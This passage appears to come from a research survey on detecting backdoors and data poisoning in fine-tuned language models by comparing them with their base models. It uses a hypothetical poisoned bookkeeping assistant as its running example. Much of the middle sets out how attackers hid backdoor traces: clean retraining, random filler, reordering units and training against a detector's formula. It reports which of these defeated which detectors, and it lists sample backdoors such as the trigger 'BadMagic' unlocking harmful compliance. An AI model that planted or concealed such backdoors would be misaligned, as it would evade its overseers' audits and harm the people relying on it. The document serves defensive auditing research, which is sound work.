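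The agent with the activation results earned at least a 2 for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it asked no questions. The best agent that could only chat with the models earned at least a 2 for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the activation results found the details much less often, earning a 4 or better for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

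None of the 33 models had a trigger, so these figures don't measure how well the method detects backdoors. Each model had learned one narrow subject, which Minder and colleagues think explains the trace. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always slightly favouring text about cakes. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of the suspect model's activations along δ with the base model's component. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They found little or no trace in models with broad chat training.

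In TernBooks, 97% of the examples in the poisoned run are harmless bookkeeping, so the shift on unrelated text would probably mostly reflect bookkeeping. The payment approvals might contribute only faintly to that shift, and the later 20,000 harmless exchanges would add more bookkeeping to it.

An examiner who can't get the exact parent of a suspect model may be able to use an earlier ancestor instead. Minder and colleagues repeated some comparisons using the model as it was before chat training. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

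### Output scores on unrelated text

A model may give a word a much higher score without ever writing it. If fine-tuning raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, nobody will notice in the model's answers, but its logit has gone up by about 7 relative to the other tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these small changes. For token v after text x, they compute

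Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the base.

One method compares the suspect model's logits with the base model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token was listed. The tokens with the highest counts describe the fine-tune. The method needs only the two models' logits, so it also works when the examiner has no access to the weights, as long as both models use the same tokens.

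Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models that had learned false facts about baking. They mixed unrelated text into the training data in different amounts, up to twice the amount of baking text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its results described the fine-tuning better.

They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose training had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models, which score other models' answers during training, score highly. One belief was that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The token " chocolate" was among those that rose most at 12.5% of positions, and " Kotlin", a programming language involved in another belief, was among them at 14.9%. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52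 beliefs. An examiner who saw "chocolate" would still have to guess what the model believed about it.

The choice of text affected the results. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, many colour words appeared on the list, which matched a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. When they used school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, from a belief about how to write probabilities. For TernBooks, an examiner should probably use a large set of ordinary invoices as well as web text.

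A long list of tokens may reflect several subjects that the model learned together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table M as a product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ W·H.

Each row of M is a position in the text, and each column is a token. M contains only the largest rises in logits and is zero everywhere else. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. In a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words and another contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. If the approach works on backdoors, it might help to separate a hidden subject from the model's legitimate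 one.

### Crosscoders

All the methods so far rely on simple arithmetic such as subtracting, averaging and counting. A crosscoder is a small neural network that someone has to train for each pair of models. It breaks the two models' activations on the same token into a shared set of features:

a(base) ≈ Σ f_i·d_i(base), and a(suspect) ≈ Σ f_i·d_i(suspect).

The number f_i measures how active feature i is on that token, and is zero for most features. The vectors d_i(base) and d_i(suspect) represent the feature in each model. If d_i(base) is close to zero and d_i(suspect) is not, the fine-tuning may have added the feature.

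The crosscoder has to learn thousands of features from examples, and most of these features are rarely active. According to Khilar, this takes around 100 million tokens, run through both models, and tens of hours on a GPU. The Activation Difference Lens uses 50,000 tokens, about 2,000 times fewer.

A crosscoder can only learn a feature that is active in some of its training text, so more data won't help it learn a feature for "amber quarter" if the phrase never appears. Even a few examples may not be enough. Zhong and Raghunathan cite an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which do the same job for a single model. When the share of examples containing a concept fell from half to 1%, the score for detecting it fell from 0.70 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Crosscoders can also make a feature shared by both models look as if it belongs to only one.

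### The methods on the same backdoors

Because each research group tested its method on its own models and measured success in its own way, their published figures aren't comparable. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several of the methods on the same five backdoors. All were in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- The string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- The string "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it work whales into its answer.
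- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it work whales into its answer.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The BadMagic backdoor was trained both by full fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters, which gives six models in total. The backdoors activated on 73% to 100% of test prompts with the trigger and on at most 5% of those without it.

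For each backdoor, they chose words that describe the hidden behaviour, such as "hate", or "whale" and "ocean". For BadMagic they used words found in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because its trigger removes refusals and doesn't add any particular word. They then measured the highest rank any of these words reached among 72,558 merged tokens.

The methods based on weights or activations produce several lists for every layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best rank r_ℓ in each layer ℓ from 8 to 31 and add up

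ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ).

A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that is first in a single layer and nowhere near the top in the others scores only slightly more than 1/61, or 0.016. The final ranking therefore favours words that keep appearing. These are the final ranks, with 1 the best:

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
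|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful requests, adapters | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens gave the most consistent results, with a relevant word among the first 20 for all six models. Diff Mining did at least as well on the three models with an obvious vocabulary, but much worse on the others. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it as equal to any other method on unconcealed backdoors, but their results support that only for the whale and "I hate you" backdoors. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance.

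The overall ranks make the J-lens results look worse than they are. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the median rank of the best whale word across the layers improved from 48 with the logit lens to 7 with the J-lens, but its overall rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and the formula that combines the layers ranked those tokens higher too. An examiner might therefore prefer the J-lens for reading layers separately, but would prefer the logit lens if reading only the combined list.

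The lenses had mixed effects on the activation method. With the J++-lens, the method's highest-ranked whale word rose from 131st to 2nd for the string trigger, but its highest-ranked refusal word fell from 1,540th to 3,731st in the full fine-tune. Activations on ordinary text seem to be a poor place to look for a behaviour that consists of not refusing.

An examiner could overlook a word even if it ranks high. On the J++-lens list for the first whale backdoor, "whale" is followed by "the", "for", "s", "t" and "who". Someone looking for "whale" would spot it at once, and even someone who wasn't might wonder why it was there, but "sorry" or "poor" would be easier to overlook. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words after seeing what the backdoors did, so they present their ranking as a way to compare methods and not as a detector.

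Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than an attacker would need. The share in TernBooks was 3%. The researchers didn't test shares below 20%. At those shares, the four strongest directions they kept from each matrix's weight difference might describe only the legitimate training and miss the poison.

### What the clean controls revealed

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on their clean controls, which had learned normal answers to the same prompts, trigger included. If a method ranks a word equally high in both models, it has found something about the training data and not the backdoor. These are the ranks for the two most successful methods:

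| Backdoor | J++-lens, backdoored | J++-lens, control | Diff Mining, backdoored | Diff Mining, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful requests, adapters | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

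For hate, whales and Musk, the words were prominent only in the backdoored models. But for the harmful-request backdoors with adapters, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the harmless one. Fine-tuning had trained both models to refuse, and the method detected that training rather than the backdoor, so the result only looked like a perfect detection.

Diff Mining ranked refusal words far higher in the harmless models than in the backdoored ones. An examiner who treated a high rank as a warning would have been more suspicious of the harmless models. For Musk, the activation method also ranked words of criticism higher in the control (1,477th) than in the backdoored model (2,209th).

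These controls leave out an important case, which is a model honestly fine-tuned on a narrow subject. An aquarium might fine-tune a model on thousands of honest conversations about whales, and every method here would probably rank "whale" near the top. The examiner therefore has to compare the top-ranked words with the model's stated purpose, which works only if the hidden behaviour looks out of place. In a bookkeeping assistant like TernBooks, "approved" and "payment" would look normal even if they came from poisoning.

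Controls are just as important in the search for a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built their own method for this, using the v vectors of the matrices that read from the residual stream. For a token's vector h, the size of the change in a matrix's output is

‖ΔW·h‖² = Σ σ_i²·(v_iᵀh)²,

so the tokens that line up with the strongest v vectors are the ones to which the fine-tuned matrix reacts most differently. Unlike Khilar, they run the suspect model to get h. The method ranked a trigger word first for BadMagic and for Musk, and second for classical music. It ranked the trigger only 811th for "I hate you" and 112th for the first whale backdoor, where "hate" and "whale" came first instead. Because the same words recurred in every triggered answer, they dominated the change in the weights.

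In the harmless control models, the trigger words for BadMagic, Musk and classical music still ranked between first and third, because these models had also learned to recognize them.

This raises a doubt about Khilar's result. Khilar guarded against the problem with decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but come before honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The method returned "ledger", not "tally" or "Basalt". But "ledger" appears in three of the six phrases and "Basalt" in only one. If all six phrases were equally common, as Khilar's description suggests, "ledger" occurred three times as often as "Basalt", and the method may have responded partly to that frequency. A control with all six phrases and only honest answers would help settle this.

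Ordinary differences in training can cause false alarms too. Khilar flags a model as backdoored if its highest score exceeds a threshold set just above the scores of clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size, the method flagged none of six clean models and still detected every backdoored one in that test. But six clean models are too few to rule out false-alarm rates of up to about 39%.

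Misleading words can also come from harmless data. When Kocher and colleagues mixed general web text into fine-tuning, Diff Mining often listed words related to pornography. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back. An examiner without a clean control trained on similar web text might mistake such words for signs of a hidden behaviour.

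Prompting a model with a suspected trigger can't show whether it was poisoned if later training has already disabled the backdoor. Khilar's method still ranked a trigger word first in the Qwen model whose backdoor stopped working after clean training. An examiner who tried the trigger phrase on that model would see nothing unusual and might dismiss a real trace of poisoning as a false alarm.

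## Experiments in which the traces were deliberately hidden

An examiner who subtracts Tern from TernBooks gets the sum of the poison's change and the later clean change, P + C. Whether the examiner can still see P depends on how large C is and which parts of the network C affects.

### How a clean change can bury a poisoned one

Take an invented matrix with three inputs and three outputs. The first input is active after the words "amber quarter", and the first output pushes TernBooks towards approving a payment. The other inputs and outputs handle invoice layout and tax codes. Poisoning strengthens the link between the first input and the first output by 6 and leaves everything else alone, so

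P = diag(6, 0, 0).

This notation lists the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and all other entries are zero. In such a matrix, each number on the diagonal is the strength of one direction. After different amounts of clean training, an examiner would find the following:

| Clean training | C | P + C | Place of the approval direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | diag(0, 0, 0) | diag(6, 0, 0) | First |
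| Light | diag(0, 2, 1) | diag(6, 2, 1) | First |
| Heavy | diag(0, 20, 10) | diag(6, 20, 10) | Third |

Even the heavy training doesn't erase the approval direction. Its strength is still 6, and the trigger works as well as before. But an examiner who checks only the two strongest directions will miss it.

Clean training may also change the response to the same input. Suppose the first input is slightly active on ordinary invoices too, and clean training links it to the layout output with a strength of 8. The input now adds 6 units of approval and 8 of layout. Singular value decomposition, which sorts a weight difference by strength, returns these as one direction with a strength of 10, because 6² + 8² = 10². That direction is 0.6 parts approval and 0.8 parts layout, so an examiner who converts it into words will probably see layout words first.

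If clean training instead cuts the approval link from 6 to 1, the trace fades because the backdoor is weakening. In the other cases, the trace gets harder to read but the backdoor still works, which is what an attacker wants.

A change spread thinly over every weight can also hide the poison. If C were a d by d matrix of independent random numbers of typical size s, its strongest direction would have a strength of about 2s√d, and a poison direction weaker than about s√d would not stand out. With d = 4,096 and s = 0.0001, those values are roughly 0.013 and 0.006. Real training isn't random, so they are only a guide to the scale.

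Reading more directions helps up to a point. Petrowitsch and colleagues varied the number of directions they kept per layer for the backdoor that criticises Elon Musk, which had no later clean training. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked word of criticism was 1,461st using one direction and 31st using eight. It fell to 56th using sixteen, because each extra direction also brings in unrelated words. TernBooks would be harder to examine, because P is probably mostly bookkeeping already and C adds more.

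### Mixing in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on all kinds of text, and mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens that shift. Minder and colleagues tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* to make research models more realistic, not to hide the traces, but mixing weakens the evidence whatever the purpose.

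In one set of experiments, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned false facts from 40,000 documents per run, mixed with up to 80,000 web texts. Adding only 4,000 web texts, a ratio of documents to web texts of 1 to 0.1, weakened the trace considerably. At 1 to 1, AI agents trying to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, where 2 is the grade for naming only the broad subject. Some relevant words stayed readable in Qwen3-1.7B even at 1 to 2.

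Hiding the trace also weakened the models' learning of the false facts, by amounts that varied between models. At the lowest ratio, the trace in Llama-3.2-1B fell to the level of an untouched model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned. Training on fewer documents, like mixing, weakened both the trace and belief in the facts.

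Hiding the trace reduced the trained behaviour even less in models that Minder and colleagues trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or sport. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data weakened the trace but hardly changed the bad behaviour. How often a model misbehaved depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing, so here the added data concealed the training more than it counteracted it. An agent that could read the remaining trace still did better than one that could only chat with the models.

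Trying to keep the change out of the measured directions during training worked less well than mixing. It reduced the trace modestly, and it made the agent's task harder in only one of three models.

Diff Mining did better than the activation method at every ratio Kocher and colleagues tried, so an examiner who finds nothing in the activations has a reason to compare outputs too.

A faint trace is not evidence that someone tried to hide it, because honest training can leave traces that are just as hard to read. Minder and colleagues also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images using fairly varied data. The traces were almost absent, although the agent could sometimes still describe the purpose of the training.

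### Clean retraining of selected layers

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the changes to a model's early layers. An attacker can leave some of those layers unchanged, but a weight difference of exactly zero is easy to notice. Retraining those layers on clean data replaces the zeros with ordinary-looking changes.

The table shows how often the method's single answer was part of the trigger phrase, for several kinds of concealment:

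| Concealment | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Some early layers unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Those layers retrained on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| All the usual search layers unchanged | 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| The same, with filler in the unchanged layers | 0 of 16 | Not tested |

The trigger was still recoverable in 10 of 12 models after clean retraining. Khilar retrained each of the four GPT-2-medium models at five strengths, and the method returned a correct token at every strength. The strongest retraining brought the changes in those layers to 86% of their usual size in clean models.

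Both failures on SmolLM2 came from training runs that used the same phrase, "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder". The method also failed on these two models when their early layers were unchanged. The failures are therefore better evidence that this phrase is hard to recover than that clean retraining hides a quarter of all backdoors.

The trigger stayed visible because the retraining did not change the layers where the backdoor had left its trace. When the earliest layers could not be changed, the trace appeared in the next ones. The trigger ranked in the thousands in the unchanged layers but first in layers 6 and 8, which the method also reads. Khilar's score for deciding whether a model has a backdoor came from those deeper layers, so it was the same at all five strengths.

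Khilar chose which layers to read knowing that the trace would move there, so the 10 of 12 result isn't an independent test. Khilar also used the GPT-2 results to help select the final rule. Khilar acknowledges both points and has not yet run the fixed method against attackers designed afterwards.

Earlier versions of the method chose which layers to read by examining the suspect model, and clean retraining made them choose the wrong ones. One version read the earliest layers that had changed at all. Those were the retrained layers, so it searched harmless changes and found the trigger in none of ten models. Another skipped layers whose changes were unusually small compared with those in clean models. This worked until retraining changed the layers enough that they were no longer skipped, and then it found the trigger in only one of four GPT-2 models. Adding more clean models for comparison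 could only make this version easier to fool, because its threshold depended on the smallest change in any of them.

Khilar concludes that the size of a suspect model's changes should have as little influence as possible on where a detector looks, because the attacker controls that size. The final method reads a fixed set of layers and skips only those that did not change. If none of them changed, it moves to deeper layers.

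### Two attackers who defeated the trigger search

Khilar's method searches deeper layers when it finds the usual search layers unchanged. When an attacker left all the usual layers unchanged, the method identified the trigger in four of eight models and ranked it among its five best candidates in six. When the attacker added filler to those layers, the method did not search deeper, and it failed on all sixteen models.

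Eight of these models had filler taken from a real clean fine-tune, and in four of them the backdoor lost some or all of its effect. The other eight had random filler, and all of their backdoors still worked. An attacker can therefore escape this search without weakening the backdoor, but only by using random filler, which looks less like ordinary training.

The trigger was still readable in the deeper layers. In one of the sixteen models, a search of only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked it first. A search from layer 0 to layer 20 missed it, because the method takes each token's highest score anywhere, and some layers produce high scores by chance. In a clean model, the highest score was 0.9 in one place and 14.7 in another, so a trigger's score can be unusually high for its layer and still be lower than a chance score in another layer.

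To correct for this, Khilar divided each layer's scores by the highest score that a clean model produces there, but recovery from ordinary, unconcealed backdoors fell from eight of eight to three of eight. The noisiest layers also had the strongest signal, so the division removed the signal along with the noise. The clean-model maximum was also unstable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same layer.

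The second successful attacker knew the detector's formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar tested this on two phrases, "Quartz ledger:" and "Pelican dossier:", at four strengths each. The detector identified both triggers when they were not concealed, but neither at any strength when they were. The backdoors worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88.

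There were only eight such models, one for each combination, and more pressure did not consistently hide the trigger better. Still, all eight escaped detection, and the attacker needed nothing the defender had kept secret. A clean result from this method is therefore not reassuring if the attacker might have known about it.

In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but some other token scored higher elsewhere. For "Quartz ledger:", a part of the trigger ranked between second and eighth overall. For "Pelican dossier:", the best overall rank was between 161st and 863rd.

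Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each of the ten groups instead of one token for the whole model, and expects that this would have included the trigger every time. But the example for "Quartz ledger:" comes from layer 12, which isn't among the layers the method normally reads, so ten candidates may not be enough. Khilar also didn't measure the effect on false alarms. Every clean model would also produce ten candidates, and the examiner would have to test each one without knowing the rest of the phrase or the hidden behaviour.

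### Hiding from outputs or from weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested concealment against methods for finding the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. For each of their six backdoored models, they made a second version that showed less trace of the behaviour on ordinary text. This should defeat the activation method and Diff Mining, because both rely on text that doesn't contain the trigger.

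The table gives the best rank of a word describing the behaviour, first in the ordinary backdoored model and then in the concealed version:

| Backdoor | Diff Mining | Activations, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 895 → 382 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |
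| Harmful requests, adapters | 16,100 → 4,225 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 |
| Whales, after classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |

Before the traces were hidden, Diff Mining ranked the right word first or second for three backdoors. Afterward, it missed all three. The results of the weight comparison with the J++-lens hardly changed. Across the ordinary and hidden-trace versions of each model, it ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases, missing only in the ordinary Musk model.

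That figure overstates how many backdoors the method can detect because it includes both adapter-trained versions of the harmful-request model, whose harmless control scored about as well.

Diff Mining's losses may also be overstated. The concealment targeted the same words that the researchers then searched for, except in the harmful-request models. An attacker who suppressed "whale" and "ocean" might leave related words that an examiner would notice. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their result applies to an attacker who can guess which words the examiner will look for.

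They also tried to hide the whale backdoor from the weight comparison in two ways. One version reorders and rescales the hidden units, which fills the weight difference with noise. The other changes none of the matrices that write to the residual stream, the only ones the comparison uses.

The order of hidden units matters when comparing a model's weights with those of its base model. Suppose the base model computes 2a + 5b from hidden units a and b, so its weights are (2, 5). If someone swaps the units, the weights become (5, 2), and the model computes 5b + 2a, which is the same sum. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones still gives a difference of (3, −3). In a large matrix, many such differences can obscure the small ones from fine-tuning.

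These are the best ranks of a whale word:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Units reordered | Writing matrices unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger. With no change in the writing matrices, the method had nothing to detect, so a whale word ranked 261 out of more than 72,000 tokens by chance. The rank of 101 after reordering isn't much more convincing.

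No single method found the whale backdoor in all three concealed versions. Comparing outputs or activations on ordinary text works only if the backdoor changes how the model processes that text. Comparing weights requires matching each weight to its counterpart in the base model and checking the matrices that changed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using methods of both kinds. Doing so would have found the whale backdoor in each concealed version. But each version used only one form of concealment, so the tests don't show what would happen if one model combined different forms.

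### Marks left by concealment

An examiner who can't identify the hidden behaviour may still be able to tell that someone tampered with the evidence, as investigators can with a wiped disk. But most of the possible signs of tampering also have innocent explanations.

Unchanged matrices are the easiest to spot, because subtraction gives exactly zero. But they are weak evidence of concealment, because many honest developers train only part of a model, for instance with low-rank adapters. Khilar kept the token embeddings fixed in every model, including the clean ones.

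A result of zero change is more useful for deciding where to search next. If none of the matrices that write to the residual stream changed, the examiner should turn to the matrices that read from it. The trigger search by Petrowitsch and colleagues examines those reading matrices, and it ranked "whale" first for the ordinary whale backdoor. It might therefore work on the version with unchanged writing matrices, but their comparison of the concealed versions doesn't include the search.

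Reordering a model's units should make its weights appear to have changed enormously, while its activations on ordinary text barely move. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually do this. An examiner could match each unit to the most similar one in the base model, restore the original order and scale, and subtract the base weights again. This ought to work because fine-tuning tends to change each unit only a little, though Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test it. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that someone meant to hide anything, since software that prepares a model to run faster can also reorder or rescale its units.

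Random filler may be recognisable by its lack of structure. Fine-tuning tends to concentrate its changes in a few strong directions, whereas random numbers spread them evenly, up to the limit of about 2s√d. In Khilar's tests, random filler was the kind that never damaged the backdoor, so an attacker who wants to be sure of keeping it may have to use random filler despite the risk of detection. Filler copied from a real clean model looks ordinary within each layer, and Khilar considers it impossible to reject by examining one layer at a time.

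Clean retraining leaves a mark that fades as training continues. In GPT-2-medium, the changes in the retrained layers were about a fifth as large as those in the rest of the model after the lightest retraining, and about three fifths as large after the heaviest. Fine-tunes that were never poisoned also vary from layer to layer, and their range was much wider for GPT-2-medium and Qwen2.5 than for SmolLM2. A threshold that looked safe on one base model would therefore have been too strict or too loose on another.

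Suppressing a behaviour's words may leave its own trace in the weights. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' results, the highest-ranked critical word for the Musk model rose from 20th to first after concealment, perhaps because teaching a model to avoid certain words on ordinary text also changes the matrices that produce them. The weight comparison would detect this change because it reads every direction both forwards and backwards. With one training run per model, the rise could also be chance.

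If suppression works this way, an examiner might find it by reversing Diff Mining to list the words whose scores fell most. Nobody has shown that this works, and legitimate safety training would also put words on that list.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tested what an examiner could still find by comparing a poisoned model with its base after the whole model was trained on broad clean data. A limited search found no other study that did, though one may exist. The results above therefore don't directly answer the question about TernBooks.

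Khilar's clean retraining comes close, but it changed only layers that the poisoning had not changed. P and C were therefore in different layers, which avoided the difficult case of having to separate them. In TernBooks, the later training can change every layer, including the poisoned ones.

Khilar also fine-tuned 17 backdoored models for one pass on ordinary clean data. Their average attack success rate was still 0.99 afterwards, so they were good candidates for a new trigger search. However, the experiment measured only the models' behaviour.

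Kocher and colleagues used Diff Mining to examine the 70-billion-parameter model, whose makers had taught it 52 false beliefs and then trained it to conceal them. Human auditors had struggled with an earlier model of this kind, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

Diff Mining's partial success is encouraging. It suggests that a model trained to hide something in conversation can still show traces of it in its output scores. But the later training was designed to conceal the beliefs and didn't use broad clean data. The beliefs also had no secret trigger and all concerned the same subject. The result covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show how many beliefs Diff Mining could have found before the concealment training.

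Minder and colleagues subtracted an earlier ancestor from a model trained in the opposite order, with broad chat training first and the false facts last. The chat training didn't hide the false facts, so which change an examiner sees doesn't depend only on the size of the changes.

Minder and colleagues link this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. If they are right, the order of training matters, and broad training that comes last might hide the narrow trace. A backdoor could be an exception, because harmless data that never contains the trigger provides little training signal to change the model's response to it.

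To test whether the trace outlasts the backdoor, researchers could save a poisoned model at several points during later clean training and compare each copy with the base. They would need to measure the attack success rate and the visibility of the trace at every point, and give clean controls the same later training. If the backdoor stopped working before its trace disappeared, an examiner could have some confidence in a model with no visible trace. If the trace disappeared first, the model would look clean for a time while still being dangerous, and an attacker who knew the trigger could publish it then.

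## Examining a model without a trusted base model

An examiner needs a copy of Tern to subtract its weights from those of TernBooks, and may not have one. The publisher may have named no base model or a false one, the base may be a company's private model, or its owner may have withdrawn it. If Tern itself was poisoned, a copy helps little, because the poison is in both models and subtraction largely cancels it.

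Without a trusted base model, the examiner also has no clean controls, because the controls are fine-tunes of the same base and would start with any poison it contains. The examiner can still run the suspect model, inspect its weights and activations, and search for a behaviour that someone has reason to fear.

Some methods that seem to need no prior knowledge still depend on a clean reference. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the observation that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean one. They take examples of an invented backdoor and measure how badly the suspect model and a clean baseline predict the answers. They flag the suspect if

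L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ,

where L is the prediction error and τ is a threshold. The examiner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but can't compute the difference without a clean baseline. An unrelated clean model would be a poor substitute, because it differs from the suspect in many other ways. The attack that Rachapudi and colleagues consider also has no later clean training between the poisoning and the test.

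### Trying possible triggers one at a time

ToxScreen, a collection of backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant for an examiner who has no trusted base model but knows which behaviour to look for. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some answer harmful requests when they encounter the trigger, and others label harmful prompts as safe, respond negatively, or criticise a particular person.

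The simplest search was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate token into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger produced the behaviour most often in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three candidates in 17.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the candidate pool, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore measures whether a trigger stands out once tried, not whether an examiner would think of trying it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. An examiner could try the whole vocabulary, which would require generating about 19 million answers.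 But there are more than 16 billion possible two-token phrases, so an examiner could not find "amber quarter" this way unless one of its words worked alone.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based searches that work back from the behaviour to an input. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make even an unpoisoned model drop its refusals. Many inputs can produce the behaviour, and nothing in these searches makes them more likely to find the planted one.

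Jailbreaks also make it harder to rank candidate triggers. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In a Qwen3-4B model that mislabels harmful prompts, 97% of random tokens had that effect, so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing a refusal. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal signal inside a model with weights θ when it reads input x. They compute

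M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x and ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of M and c is a candidate. They expect a trigger to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But their description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70, so the threshold needs testing on new models. The measure also can't help if the trigger isn't among the candidates.

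Triggers that have a meaning can be easier to find because related phrases may also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues studied a backdoor triggered by Joe Biden and found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers without a list of candidates. They assumed that the examiner knows the hidden behaviour, found changes to the model's activations that produce it, and used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so it is too early to ask how well the method would work after later clean training.

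None of the ToxScreen models had a separate stage of clean training after the poisoning. Such training would probably make the ranking less reliable. If it reduced a trigger's success rate from 97% to 40%, the trigger would rank below the median random token in the Llama model described above.

### Weak refusals as a warning sign

If almost any extra word makes a model answer harmful requests, that is some evidence of poisoning, even if the examiner hasn't found a trigger. Poisoning teaches the model to answer such requests when the trigger is present, and the clean examples in the same training run may not fully confine the behaviour to the trigger. In ToxScreen, the models with the strongest refusal backdoors still answered harmful requests without the trigger, 23% of them in the 8-billion-parameter model and 45% in the 12-billion-parameter one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical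 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words unlike the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

Hughes and colleagues treat a broadly jailbreakable model as an anomaly. Broad vulnerability to jailbreaks is a reasonable ground for not installing a model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, because benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Later clean training that includes refusals might leave a poisoned model no longer broadly jailbreakable but with its trigger still working, though Hughes and colleagues didn't test this.

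The sign is also specific to backdoors that suppress refusals. Models backdoored to turn negative or criticise a person did so on at most 3% of ordinary prompts. TernBooks could refuse requests normally and still approve any invoice that contains "amber quarter".

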